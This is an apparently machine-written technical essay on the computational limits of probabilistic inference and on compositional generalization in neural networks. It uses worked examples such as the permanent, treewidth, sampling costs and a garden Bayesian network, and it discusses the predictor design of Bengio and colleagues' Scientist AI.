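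where the sum runs over all the ways σ of giving each worker a different job. This is the permanent of the matrix A. With two workers, let the first pick job 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3. The permanent is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Given that the workers picked different jobs, the probability that the first picked job 1 is 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78.

The permanent in the denominator is a partition function, the total weight of all permitted arrangements, which we divide by to get probabilities. For 20 workers, it has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them have a minus sign, which makes it possible to compute the determinant in a few thousand operations. The fastest known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps for n workers.

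In the 1970s Leslie Valiant asked whether the permanent, too, has a small arithmetic circuit, meaning a short sequence of additions and multiplications that can reuse earlier results. VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that have such circuits. VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over all settings of some true-or-false variables. The sum over the variables a query leaves out has the same form. The permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so a small circuit for it would make VP and VNP equal.

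On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, each with a version for the proof checker Lean. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), and OpenAI's gives a similar bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but only slowly. With a hidden constant of 1, Anthropic's equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3), which is about n^2.7 for a million workers. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out computing permanents of realistic size, although every known method needs circuits far larger than the bound.

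Neural networks can also do more than add and multiply. For instance, they can compare and round numbers. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow cautions that arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the theorem does not settle P versus NP or the corresponding question about ordinary circuits. The theorem applies most directly to world models that consist of sums and products.

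Good approximations are still possible. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published an efficient randomized method for approximating the permanent of any matrix without negative entries, as closely as we like. Probabilities are never negative, so the method works for the example of the workers and their jobs. For a predictor that may make small errors, the permanent is therefore less of an obstacle than the lamp, where even a rough answer is hard to compute.

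### When inference is easy

Many world models allow shortcuts in computing answers. Suppose whether it rains on each of 1,000 days depends only on whether it rained the day before, and we want the probability of rain on the last day. Summing over every possible history takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. If we instead work forward one day at a time and keep only the probability of rain on the current day, we need only a few thousand operations.

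Treewidth measures how well this trick works for other patterns of links. We remove variables one at a time, and each removal creates a table over the variables linked to the one removed. The treewidth w is the number of variables in the largest such table, when we choose the removal order that keeps this number smallest. Inference over n true-or-false variables then takes roughly n·2^(w+1) steps. The chain of days has treewidth 1. A 30-by-30 grid of variables, each linked to its neighbours, has treewidth 30 and takes about 2 × 10¹² steps, which is feasible, but a 100-by-100 grid takes more than 10³⁴.

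In the lamp example, the conditions can link any coin to any other, and treewidth can grow in proportion to the number of coins. A causal model that covers physics, markets and gossip may have sparsely connected parts, but there is no reason to expect low treewidth overall.

The shortcut can also fail in thinly connected models if some variables are continuous. Polytrees are networks with no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, and inference in them takes linear time when all variables are discrete. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that once continuous variables are added, no efficient method can guarantee an absolute error below 0.5 unless P = NP. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. A single continuous variable can hold a running total that depends on every earlier choice, so a lot of information can pass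 through a narrow connection.

Another way around the difficulty is to use a model without extreme probabilities. As Huggins explains, Dagum and Luby found an efficient randomized method for such models. Each value of each variable has a ratio, its highest probability under any state of its direct causes divided by its lowest, and the largest such ratio must not grow faster than a polynomial. In the garden, wet grass has a probability of 0.9 after rain and 0 without rain or sprinkler, so the ratio is infinite. If dew wetted the grass on 1% of the days with neither, the largest ratio would be 90. In the lamp example, the query is hard because strict logical rules connect the coins to the lamp.

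But this guarantee weakens as the amount of evidence grows. Such methods simulate the unobserved variables and weight each simulated world by how probable it makes the evidence. If each piece of evidence can change the weight by a factor of 5, 20 pieces can change it by 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴. A few worlds that the sampler rarely draws can then largely determine the answer.

### The cost of long lists of evidence

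Rejection sampling is simpler still and works for any model we can simulate, whatever its treewidth. We simulate many worlds, discard those that don't match the evidence, and see how often the statement y is true in the rest. One match takes 1/P(evidence) simulations on average. About 2,500 matches reduce the typical error to 0.01 or less, so the garden's query about rain given wet grass needs about 5,000 simulated days.

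By the chain rule, the probability of a list of facts shrinks exponentially with its length unless the earlier facts make the later ones almost certain. The table shows how many simulations are needed to get one match, for different probabilities of each fact given the earlier ones.

| Facts in the evidence | Each 90% probable | Each 70% probable | Each 50% probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 32 |
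| 20 | 8 | 1,300 | 10⁶ |
| 40 | 68 | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 100 | 38,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

So a network of practical size may be able to handle a medical record with 40 mostly unsurprising results, but it cannot handle one with 40 results that could each have gone either way. The same factor also limits training a network on simulated worlds.

Sampling works for the lamp if a good share of all outcomes satisfy the list. If none do, the lamp lights with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³¹, and we could simulate for the age of the universe without seeing it lit. We can't always tell in advance which case we are in. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that even deciding whether the required number of samples is finite is NP-hard, since it is finite only if the probability isn't zero.

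### Typical queries

The hardness results imply that every network of practical size gets some long query wrong. They leave open whether it gets many wrong, or any that someone would ask. Fortnow similarly writes in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP is compatible with "SAT solvers and neural nets that work just fine" on the problems people care about. Real lists of conditions often have structure that a solver can use, and any outcome that satisfies a list proves that the list can be satisfied.

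Small changes in the wording of a query can also determine whether it is hard. Suppose we don't know whether the lamp is lit. A linear-time method can then tell us whether the hundred coins are at least as likely as not to satisfy the list, for any list with three coins per condition. If we instead learn that the lamp is lit and ask whether the master coin is at least as likely to be heads as tails, the problem is NP-complete.

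We therefore can't expect a network to have low worst-case error, but it may achieve low average error, depending on which queries are averaged. Some hard queries come from ordinary settings. Suppose a bank encrypts a long, publicly known message with a secret random key, and the query asks for the probability that the key's first binary digit is 1, given the message and its encrypted form. Usually only one key fits, so the posterior probability is very close to 0 or 1. Anyone with a network that reliably returned this probability could break the cipher by querying each digit of the key in turn. Typical queries here are hard by design, because a cipher that is secure for only a few keys is useless.

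That hardness is an assumption, and it can fail. In December 2026, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told US agencies of discoveries affecting some encryption systems in use, although the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. As long as a cipher remains unbroken, a practical network can do no better on the bank's query than answer about 0.5. Under J that is a large error, since the posterior answer is near 0 or 1, but it wouldn't mislead anyone who wanted to know how much they could learn about the key from the network.

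## Do networks answer new combinations of familiar parts?

A network of practical size could in principle correctly answer the many queries that take little computation, but training still has to find the right settings. Almost every query that arises in use will be new to the network, though its parts will usually be familiar. The training data may not include a query about a day with wet grass, strong wind and a broken sprinkler, but it will include each of these facts many times in other combinations. Compositional generalization means correctly answering queries that are new combinations of parts that each occurred in training.

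Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) define compositional generalization formally in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. Each problem has a list of attributes. The training support is the set of lists that can occur in training. The product space contains every list we can build by giving each attribute a value that it has somewhere in the support. For example, if training includes problems with only requirement A and problems with only requirement B, the product space also contains problems with both. Suppose a model matches the true conditional distribution for every list in the support. It generalizes compositionally if it also matches on a strictly larger set of lists within the product space. That set may leave out combinations that make no sense.

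For the doctor who can order 40 tests, each test is an attribute that can be unknown, positive or negative. If training queries have at most one known result, the support contains 81 lists, while the product space contains 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹. Whether the answers for those 81 lists can determine the answers for all the others depends on how the results combine.

### An additive rule and one interaction

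Suppose 1% of patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 99, and suppose the test results are independent of one another once we know whether the patient has it. Each result then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the other results are. If a positive result multiplies the odds by 10 for test A and by 5 for test B, the probability of disease is 10/109 (about 0.09) after a positive test A alone, 5/104 (about 0.05) after a positive test B alone, and 50/149 (about 0.34) after both. We can work out the probability after both without training on any query with two results.

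On a logarithmic scale the factors add up:

log-odds(disease | results) = b + s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₀.

Here b is the log-odds before any test, and sᵢ is the contribution of test i, which is zero if the doctor skipped it. The rule has 81 unknown numbers (b and two for each test), so the answers to the 81 queries with at most one test result determine all 3⁴⁰ answers. One more test would add two training queries and triple the number of answers.

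Suppose that tests A and B use the same blood sample, and that a contaminated sample tends to make both positive. Two positive results might multiply the odds by only 12, which makes the probability of disease about 0.11 instead of 0.34. The formula needs an extra term for the pair, and the 81 training answers contain no information about it. Learning such terms for every pair of tests takes another 3,120 queries, and terms for every trio take 79,040 more. If any group of results can interact, including all 40 at once, the network needs all 3⁴⁰ queries.

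The garden has an interaction too. Before any evidence, the odds of rain are 0.25. Wet grass multiplies them by 2.25 and "sprinkler off" multiplies them by 1.8, so the additive rule gives odds of about 1, or a probability of 0.50, given both facts. The correct probability is 1, because only rain can wet the grass when the sprinkler is off.

### What a guarantee requires

An additive rule is one case of a more general form, f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)), in which each function φ processes one part of the input and C combines the results. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved when a model that matches such a function on the training data also matches it on every new combination. The model has to use the same C, and every value of every part has to occur in training. Each part must also appear in varied enough company that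 none of its effects stays hidden. (The theorem has some technical conditions as well, such as smoothness.)

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with networks that draw two shapes from a description of each shape's position, size, form and colour. In training, one shape varied while the other stayed at or near a standard setting. An ordinary network reproduced such pictures well, but over all combinations it scored −0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture. A network with a separate component for each shape and a built-in rule for overlaying them scored 0.95. The ordinary network had enough capacity for the task, since it scored 0.93 after training on random samples from all combinations. When they removed a range of positions from the training data, the structured network failed in exactly that range.

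This theorem has two important limits for a predictor of probabilities. It assumes an exact match on the training data, so it gives no bound when small errors remain, like the argument about J = 0. It also assumes that C is known. Wiedemer and colleagues consider that approximately true for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but in language a network has to learn C. For a query about evidence, C includes the whole calculation that turns the evidence into a posterior probability, which is what we wanted the network to learn.

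Without a built-in C, a learner may simply add the separate effects of the parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples and which approximate certain very wide networks. In their setting, the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. They proved that such a model's answer to a new input is a sum of values, one for each part or combination of parts that the input shares with some training example. A pair of parts that never occurred together in training adds nothing beyond the two separate values. The model can therefore fit every interaction in its training data and still only add the separate values for a new pair, as the additive rule did to get 0.50 in the garden example.

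Under this restriction, the model can learn to infer from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C" that A is larger than C, because it only needs to give each item its own value. But it cannot learn to infer from "A belongs with B" and "B belongs with C" that A belongs with C. Even on additive tasks, it can go wrong by partly memorizing the training examples or relying on a coincidental pattern in them. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the theory also described how several kinds of deep network behaved on additive tasks. The theorem covers only models with fixed representations, however, and deep networks can change theirs during training.

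Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, instead start from a network that succeeds and work out what structure it must have. Their networks turn an image into a list of numbers, from which linear classifiers predict each concept, such as whether there is a cat. Suppose the classifiers give the same, correct answers on all combinations of concepts, whichever permitted training set they learn from. Each image's numbers must then be a sum of one contribution per concept, and the directions that represent different concepts must be at right angles. With 40 yes-or-no concepts, which have about 10¹² combinations, a permitted training set can consist of one image and 40 others that each differ from it in a single concept. Several widely used vision models partly have this structure, and those with more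 of it generalize better to new combinations.

However, these classifiers only have to recognise what is in the image, and a cat is still a cat whatever else is in the picture. Wet grass, by contrast, is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinkler was on.

Redhardt and colleagues argue in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) that larger networks may not need built-in structure. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues describe that paper as one of several in which success depends on training that includes every part in sufficiently diverse combinations.

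### Which combinations to train on

Early experiments were discouraging. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "jump twice". Networks did well on randomly chosen new commands but often failed when a familiar verb appeared in a construction that had appeared in training only with other verbs. *-CFQ* (2020) tested whether more data would help networks translate English questions into a formal language. More data kept reducing errors, but new combinations remained difficult at every training size.

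*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports that a robot was trained on a third of all possible commands, each combining a verb, an adjective and a noun. It succeeded on 29% of the untrained commands when there were 48 possible commands, and on 85% when there were 180. The share used in training was the same both times, so on its own it is a poor predictor of how well a learner will generalize.

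In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked which combinations matter for training. Their simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. They chose 16 tasks in which every pair of choices (object and container, object and button, container and button) occurred exactly once. A robot trained only on these succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. A robot trained on all 64, with the same total number of demonstrations, succeeded on 78.6% of attempts overall.

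The training loss gave no warning when coverage was too thin. The table below compares robots that trained on different numbers of tasks.

| Tasks in training | Loss on those tasks | Loss on the other tasks | Success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 24% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82% |

All three robots fitted their training tasks about equally well, but a good fit to those tasks doesn't guarantee good performance on new combinations. For the same reason, a small J doesn't guarantee good answers on the combinations that matter if π leaves them out.

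Wang and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss. For the 16-task design, the bound's term for new combinations is 1.5 times the largest possible loss, so the bound excludes no possible result. This term would be just as large for any other 16 tasks that used each object four times, however badly they covered the pairs. The success of pairwise coverage here is therefore an empirical finding about these networks that the bound does not explain.

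The robot's subtasks were also nearly independent, since the button's colour doesn't affect how to pick up an object. In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. Robots trained on 12 tasks made fewer mistakes when those tasks included more combinations of first object and second container. A modular controller that received only the current step of the instruction couldn't take the second container into account, however many combinations it trained on. Wang and colleagues note that longer tasks may require training on combinations of more than two parts.

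They also found that a little extra training can greatly narrow a gap. A robot trained on four tasks, with each object, container and button appearing in one of them, succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts at the other tasks. One further demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised this to 54.7%, while training from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. The robot apparently had the skills but had not learned to connect new instructions to them. The tasks were no longer new after those demonstrations, so the 54.7% shows only how easily training can narrow a known gap, and a predictor's designers can't add an example of every query.

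### Tests that are easier than they look

Some apparently new combinations have the same effect as combinations seen in training. Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on chains of simple functions and tested them on other chains. Some models learned only from the final output, and others also learned from every intermediate result. With functions such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, models trained only on final outputs often did well on chains they had never seen. But many different chains have the same effect. For example, sorting a word's letters doesn't change which letter is most frequent.

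Accuracy was about 70% when every test chain had an equivalent in training and about 4% when none did. Pruthi and colleagues also used random one-to-one substitutions, for which no two chains are equivalent. The final-output models got every new chain of these wrong, even chains of only two functions. Results were similar when Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion adjustable settings, was fine-tuned to predict the output of computer programs. It improved substantially when training included other programs that did the same job, but very little otherwise. A test of the Scientist AI predictor could mislead in the same way if its "new" queries were paraphrases of old ones.

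Models trained on intermediate results were almost perfect on new chains of functions of the same length as those in training. Their accuracy fell when functions appeared in positions not seen in training, and when chains were much longer or shorter. The success on new chains is encouraging for the Explainer in the Scientist AI design, but the training data in the experiment supplied the correct intermediate results, whereas the Explainer has to work out which intermediate statements to use.

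Training examples can also be too easy. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained language models to write programs from 119 basic operations. For each task, the model saw three examples of a grid of coloured cells before and after a transformation, and had to write a program that performed the transformation. Training included 450 one-step programs and 100 two-step programs. The table gives the share of new two-step tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

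| Two-step programs in training | Grids chosen to rule out one-step solutions | Grids chosen without that check |
|---|---|---|
| No one-step program does the same | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| A one-step program does the same | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The model learned to combine operations only from examples that required combining them. Its success rate rose to 33.6% with 250 good examples instead of 100, but after training on those examples it succeeded on only 2.2% of three-step tasks. By analogy, long queries in which a single fact decides the answer probably wouldn't teach a predictor to combine facts.

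Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, can teach it to combine familiar parts when it can't already do so. Ma and Anand found that it made existing solutions somewhat more frequent but added no new ones. Kong and colleagues found that it led a model to break worked solutions down into reusable steps and recombine them on new problems. The results may differ because Kong and colleagues' model had to carry out given functions on strings, whereas Ma and Anand's had to discover which functions produced the result. Inferring causes from evidence is more like Ma and Anand's task, because a query doesn't list the causes that explain its evidence.

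### Networks trained on every conditional

The experiments so far have one correct output per problem. Strauss and Oliva's network, ACE, trains on random masks and returns probabilities, so it is closer to the predictor. It learns to predict one hidden value at a time. To answer a query about several unknowns, it predicts one, adds it to the known values and moves on to the next. Strauss and Oliva report that ACE does better than earlier methods on standard benchmarks for arbitrary conditional probabilities and for filling in missing data. ACE also works when the training data are incomplete.

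Benchmark results of this kind are averages over random masks and over evidence that occurs in the data, so one type of query may have very little effect on them. Suppose there are 40 variables and each mask reveals each variable with probability one half. Only about one mask in 11 million leaves fewer than five variables known, although people often ask questions that supply little evidence. If the designer instead draws the number of known variables first, with every number from 0 to 40 equally likely, about 12% of masks leave fewer than five known. Both schemes can reveal any subset of the variables, but with a limited number of training examples they will produce quite different predictors.

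The order of prediction shouldn't affect ACE's answer, but Strauss and Oliva point out that averaging its answers over several orders works like averaging several models. Averaging can only help if the answers differ, so even a network trained for every conditional isn't necessarily coherent.

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported the reversal curse, in which a language model trained only on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". For example, a model that has learned that Ada's teacher is Ben may be unable to name Ben's student. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on the forward relation alone gives the correct reversed answer no advantage over the wrong ones.

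Researchers have since traced much of the problem to word order. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models had learned inverse relations but were biased by learning text left to right. When training presented facts in both orders, accuracy was nearly equal in both directions. Masked diffusion models, which don't have to work from left to right, are also less prone to the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that some facts have no valid reversal. "A robin is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is a robin, so a network that reversed every fact would make mistakes.

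Swapping the two phrases in a conditional probability can change its value. In the garden, the probability of wet grass given rain is 0.90, but the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.36. To calculate one from the other, we also need to know how often it rains and how often the grass is wet.

Random masks include queries in both directions, but these queries differ greatly in difficulty. In Sudoku, the digit is obvious when only one cell in a row is empty, but near the start of a hard puzzle, a cell's digit may depend on almost every clue in the grid. This helps to explain why the masked diffusion model of Kim and colleagues did so much better when it chose the order in which to fill the cells.

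A predictor could similarly work out easier facts before the one in the query. But a proper Sudoku has only one solution, so each correct digit is certain. When the evidence is uncertain, the intermediate facts are uncertain too, and the system has to average over many ways of filling them in. As with sampling, it may miss the few that matter most.

### Can language carry the predictor to new statements?

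Bengio and colleagues rely on compositional generalization in Assumption 4.11 of their 2026 paper. They assume that, with enough data and computation, the predictor will have "semantic coverage" of the statements of interest. This means the predictor doesn't confidently rule out what the user meant by a query unless the data logically justify doing so.

Bengio and colleagues start from the semantic abilities that existing language models clearly have. They then appeal to semantic anchoring, in which training connects each statement to its paraphrases and translations, to what it implies and contradicts, to measurements, and to reports by people who assert it. A wrong interpretation might fit some of these but would probably conflict with others. Because new sentences combine familiar parts, Bengio and colleagues expect correct interpretations to extend to them as far as the network has learned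 these connections.

This is plausible for ordinary sentences. However, the design doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, so the predictor has to learn these abilities from the rewritten data. One of the hardest cases is also a new combination, because users will often want to ask plain factual questions about contested claims, which appear in these data mainly as reports, such as "the company stated that the drug is safe". The predictor will have seen the claim and the factual form, but seldom the two together.

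Where there are measurements, what experts report is usually true, so a network could learn the shortcut of treating "X is true" as "experts would say X". This works well on those topics but fails where experts are wrong or dishonest. To counter this, the design requires the Explainer to take into account whether a claim is true whenever it explains why someone made it, so training has to give the claim itself a probability. Bengio and colleagues say that these assumptions still need testing in any concrete system. They suggest checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether the network can answer factual questions about statements that appeared mostly as reports in training.

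Even if Assumption 4.11 is true, the predictor can be inaccurate. For example, a predictor that answered 0.5 to every query would never confidently exclude any reading. Bengio and colleagues therefore make agreement with the posterior a separate assumption. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the compositional nature of language lets the system generalize to the meaning of unseen queries, citing Proposition 4.16. But the proof of that proposition assumes that, with enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior on each query in the family, and it doesn't use the structure of language.

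### Understanding a query and computing its answer

The difference between understanding and accuracy comes from a difference between truth and probability. Knowing whether A and B are each true tells us whether "A and B" is true, but knowing the probability of each doesn't tell us the probability of "A and B". In the garden, the grass is wet with probability 0.50 and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.42. If the two were independent, both would hold with probability 0.21. The actual probability is 0.338, because the sprinkler wets the grass. A network that understands both statements and the word "and" perfectly must still learn how the two facts are connected to give the right probability.

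These connections may not show up in smaller queries at all. Suppose 40 switches control a hallway light, and the light is on exactly when an odd number of them are up. Each switch is independently up half the time. The probability that the light is on is 0 or 1 if we know the positions of all 40 switches, but 0.5 if we know only 39. A network could train on every query with up to 39 known switches, about 10¹⁹ in all, and the correct answer would always be 0.5, just as if a coin toss controlled the light. Pairwise coverage, or coverage of groups of any size up to 39, therefore wouldn't help. Yet the full query is easy to understand, and answering it only requires counting the switches that are up.

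The lamp with a hundred coins has the opposite difficulty. Each condition is simple, and the list joins them with "and", so a network that can interpret a few conditions can interpret any list. But one extra condition can eliminate the last outcome that satisfied all the others, which drops the probability that the master coin landed heads from 1/2 to 0. To detect this, the network has to process the whole list, and for some lists no network of practical size is likely to succeed.

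Answers do combine well when a small summary contains everything that matters about the earlier evidence. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, studied step-by-step computations in which each new state depends only on the previous state and the next input. A learner can solve short blocks and join them, because the state at the end of one block is all it needs to start the next. To improve an existing model using a checker that recognises correct final states, the model must usually start with a reasonable chance of getting the whole sequence right, and that chance can shrink exponentially with length. If the learner builds up from short blocks, it needs only a reasonable chance of getting a single block right.

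Their theory assumes that every step is deterministic, but the same idea applies to some probabilities. If the doctor's tests are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease, the current odds are a sufficient summary of the earlier results, and each new result multiplies those odds by a factor. If tests A and B share a blood sample, the summary must also include the result of test A until the result of test B arrives. As more tests are connected in this way, the summary must hold more results, and in the worst case it is as long as the medical record.

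## Does a structured world model make coverage unnecessary?

So far, the garden's world model has produced the correct answer to every question about the garden, even though nobody trained it on queries. If a predictor contained such a model of the real world, or could consult one, it might not matter how few queries the predictor was trained on.

### Seven numbers and three arrows

The garden's model consists of arrows and numbers. One arrow runs from rain to the sprinkler, because the gardener looks at the weather, and two more run from rain and the sprinkler to the grass. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its mechanism gives its probability for each combination of their values. The mechanisms contain the seven numbers that fixed the garden's joint distribution earlier: one for rain, two for the sprinkler and four for the grass. Multiplying the mechanisms gives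 the probability of any complete day:

P(rain, sprinkler, grass) = P(rain) · P(sprinkler | rain) · P(grass | rain, sprinkler).

This product is a factorization of the joint distribution. To find the probability of wet grass given that the sprinkler is off, we divide the probability that the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off by the probability that the sprinkler is off. The grass is never wet without rain or the sprinkler, so the first probability is that of rain, no sprinkler and wet grass, which is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. The second adds the rainy and dry days with the sprinkler off, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The result is 0.162 / 0.58, or about 0.28.

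Now suppose a visitor switches the sprinkler off for the day without looking at the sky. The gardener's rule no longer applies, so we delete the factor P(sprinkler | rain) and set the sprinkler to "off" in the remaining factors: P(wet | do(sprinkler = off)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.18. This is lower than 0.28 because the sprinkler being off is a sign of rain only if the gardener left it off. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a causal model as one in which deleting factors this way gives the right result for every intervention. On the graph, deleting a factor means erasing all arrows into the variable that someone sets from outside, as *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) explains.

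All 75 answers about the garden follow from the seven numbers and three arrows. The saving is far larger in bigger models, as long as each variable has few parents. A true-or-false variable with three true-or-false parents needs 2³ = 8 numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values.

| World model | Numbers needed | Queries they answer |
|---|---|---|
| The garden | 7 | 75 |
| 50 variables, at most three parents each | at most 400 | 8.9 × 10³⁵ |
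| 100 variables, at most three parents each | at most 800 | 1.6 × 10⁷¹ |
| Rain on 1,000 days, each depending on the day before | 3 | about 10⁷⁰¹ |

Without the limit on parents, a model of 50 variables could need more than 10¹⁵ numbers. With the limit, it fits in less than a kilobyte if each number takes 16 bits, including the 14 or so bits needed to specify each variable's parents.

The last row needs so few numbers because all the days share one mechanism. The 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues similarly requires every variable about the future to have the same mechanism as some variable about the past, on the assumption that causal laws don't change over time.

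We still have to estimate the 400 numbers from data. In the best case for structure, we know the arrows and can observe all 50 variables. Even then, estimating one number to within about 0.01 takes roughly 2,500 days on which the variable's parents have the right combination of values. If all eight combinations are equally common, 20,000 days are enough for every variable at once, but a combination that occurs on one day in a million needs 2.5 billion days. So the model still requires coverage, but of at most 400 combinations of parent values instead of 10³⁵ queries.

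### Circuits that make inference easy

Fixing an answer is not the same as computing it. The lamp's world model is also short, and its queries are hard. Probabilistic circuits are world models with a restricted form that keeps inference cheap. They build a joint distribution out of weighted sums and products. The garden has a small one, in which "clear" stands for no rain:

0.2 · rain · (0.1 · on + 0.9 · off) · (0.9 · wet + 0.1 · dry)
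+ 0.8 · clear · (0.5 · on · (0.8 · wet + 0.2 · dry) + 0.5 · off · dry)

Each word is an input, which we set to 0 if the query rules out that value and to 1 otherwise. To get the probability of wet grass, we set "dry" to 0 and everything else to 1, and the circuit gives 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. If we also set "clear" to 0, the circuit gives 0.18, so the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36.

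We never had to list the states of the sprinkler, because setting both "on" and "off" to 1 sums over them. This works however many variables the query leaves out, so two passes through the circuit, each taking time proportional to the circuit's size, give an exact answer to any query with ordinary evidence. Two restrictions make this possible. The parts of a product must be about different variables, so that summing over one variable affects only one part, and the parts of a sum must all be about the same variables.

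This circuit can also handle interventions. Replacing the weights of "on" and "off" with 0 and 1 gives 0.18 for wet grass under do(sprinkler = off), as before. This works only because those weights are the gardener's mechanism. A circuit fitted to data can have the right joint distribution even if its weights match no mechanism.

The drawback is that many short world models have no small circuit. If the lamp machine with its switches had a circuit of practical size, that single circuit would answer every lamp query, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. A designer who insists on a small circuit may therefore have to accept a cruder model of the world.

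We also have to restrict the queries. A hundred independent fair coins have a tiny circuit, but the counting problem returns when we ask about one coin given a list of requirements that each offer alternatives, as in the lamp example. Bengio and colleagues expect the conditions in their queries to have this form. Circuits solve the problem for a predictor that only has to deal with lists of plain facts, but not for one that has to answer any query we can write down.

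### Practising on a simulated world

The Scientist AI keeps the world model unrestricted and leaves inference to a network. Bengio and colleagues justify this division by arguing that describing the world is simpler than answering questions about it. Besides the rules of Go, they give the example of physics. The equations are short, and a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them, but using them to predict a molecule's properties takes a large network or a simulation that needs a lot of computation. They think the pattern "seems generally true and probably has an explanation", though they don't offer one.

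Yoshua Bengio made the same case earlier with a doctoral student, Edward Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They argue that the world model should be compact, because a large one would overfit the limited real data. They say the inference network can be as large as our resources allow, because it trains on "fake" examples that the world model generates, and only computing power limits their number.

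This argument is convincing as far as it concerns data. A Go program that imitates people can learn only from games people have played, while AlphaGo also learned from games it generated under the rules. A world model can likewise simulate rare and dangerous situations in any quantity, as developers of self-driving cars already do. Simulation therefore lets designers choose the training-query distribution π instead of taking whatever the real data contain.

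However, an unlimited supply of queries doesn't help a network that can only train on 10¹⁵ of them, which is about 10⁻²¹ of the possible queries for 50 variables with interventions. This count slightly understates what simulation provides, since one simulated day fits many queries. Any of the 50 variables can be the target and any subset of the others the evidence, so a day fits about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ evidence-only queries. But that is only about two in every billion such queries, and the network would have to process each one separately. The day also gives each query only one yes-or-no outcome, and estimating a probability takes thousands.

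So the network must generalize from simulated queries just as it would from real ones. The hope is that it will do so by learning the compact structure of the model that generated the simulated queries.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, uses multiplication to explain why structure matters. Suppose a program multiplies by looking up products in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we have learned about only those 120 products. If we know instead that the program carries out a multiplication rule, the same tests support our confidence in every other product. We can use randomly chosen tests to estimate a large neural network's average performance on queries drawn in the same way, so Worden goes too far in concluding that we can never extrapolate from tests of such a network, since nobody has a workable theory of one. But Worden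 is right that we can't assume a network follows the rule that generated its training data.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this assumption on planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

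By Newton's law, the force on a planet depends only on its mass, the sun's mass and the distance between them. A network that had learned the law should therefore need few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained their network further on a small sample of true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions on five new samples. They found a different formula for each sample, and none resembled Newton's law. Three of the five used only a mass and left out the distance. The same procedure recovered the true law every time from a model that received the planets' actual masses, positions and velocities.

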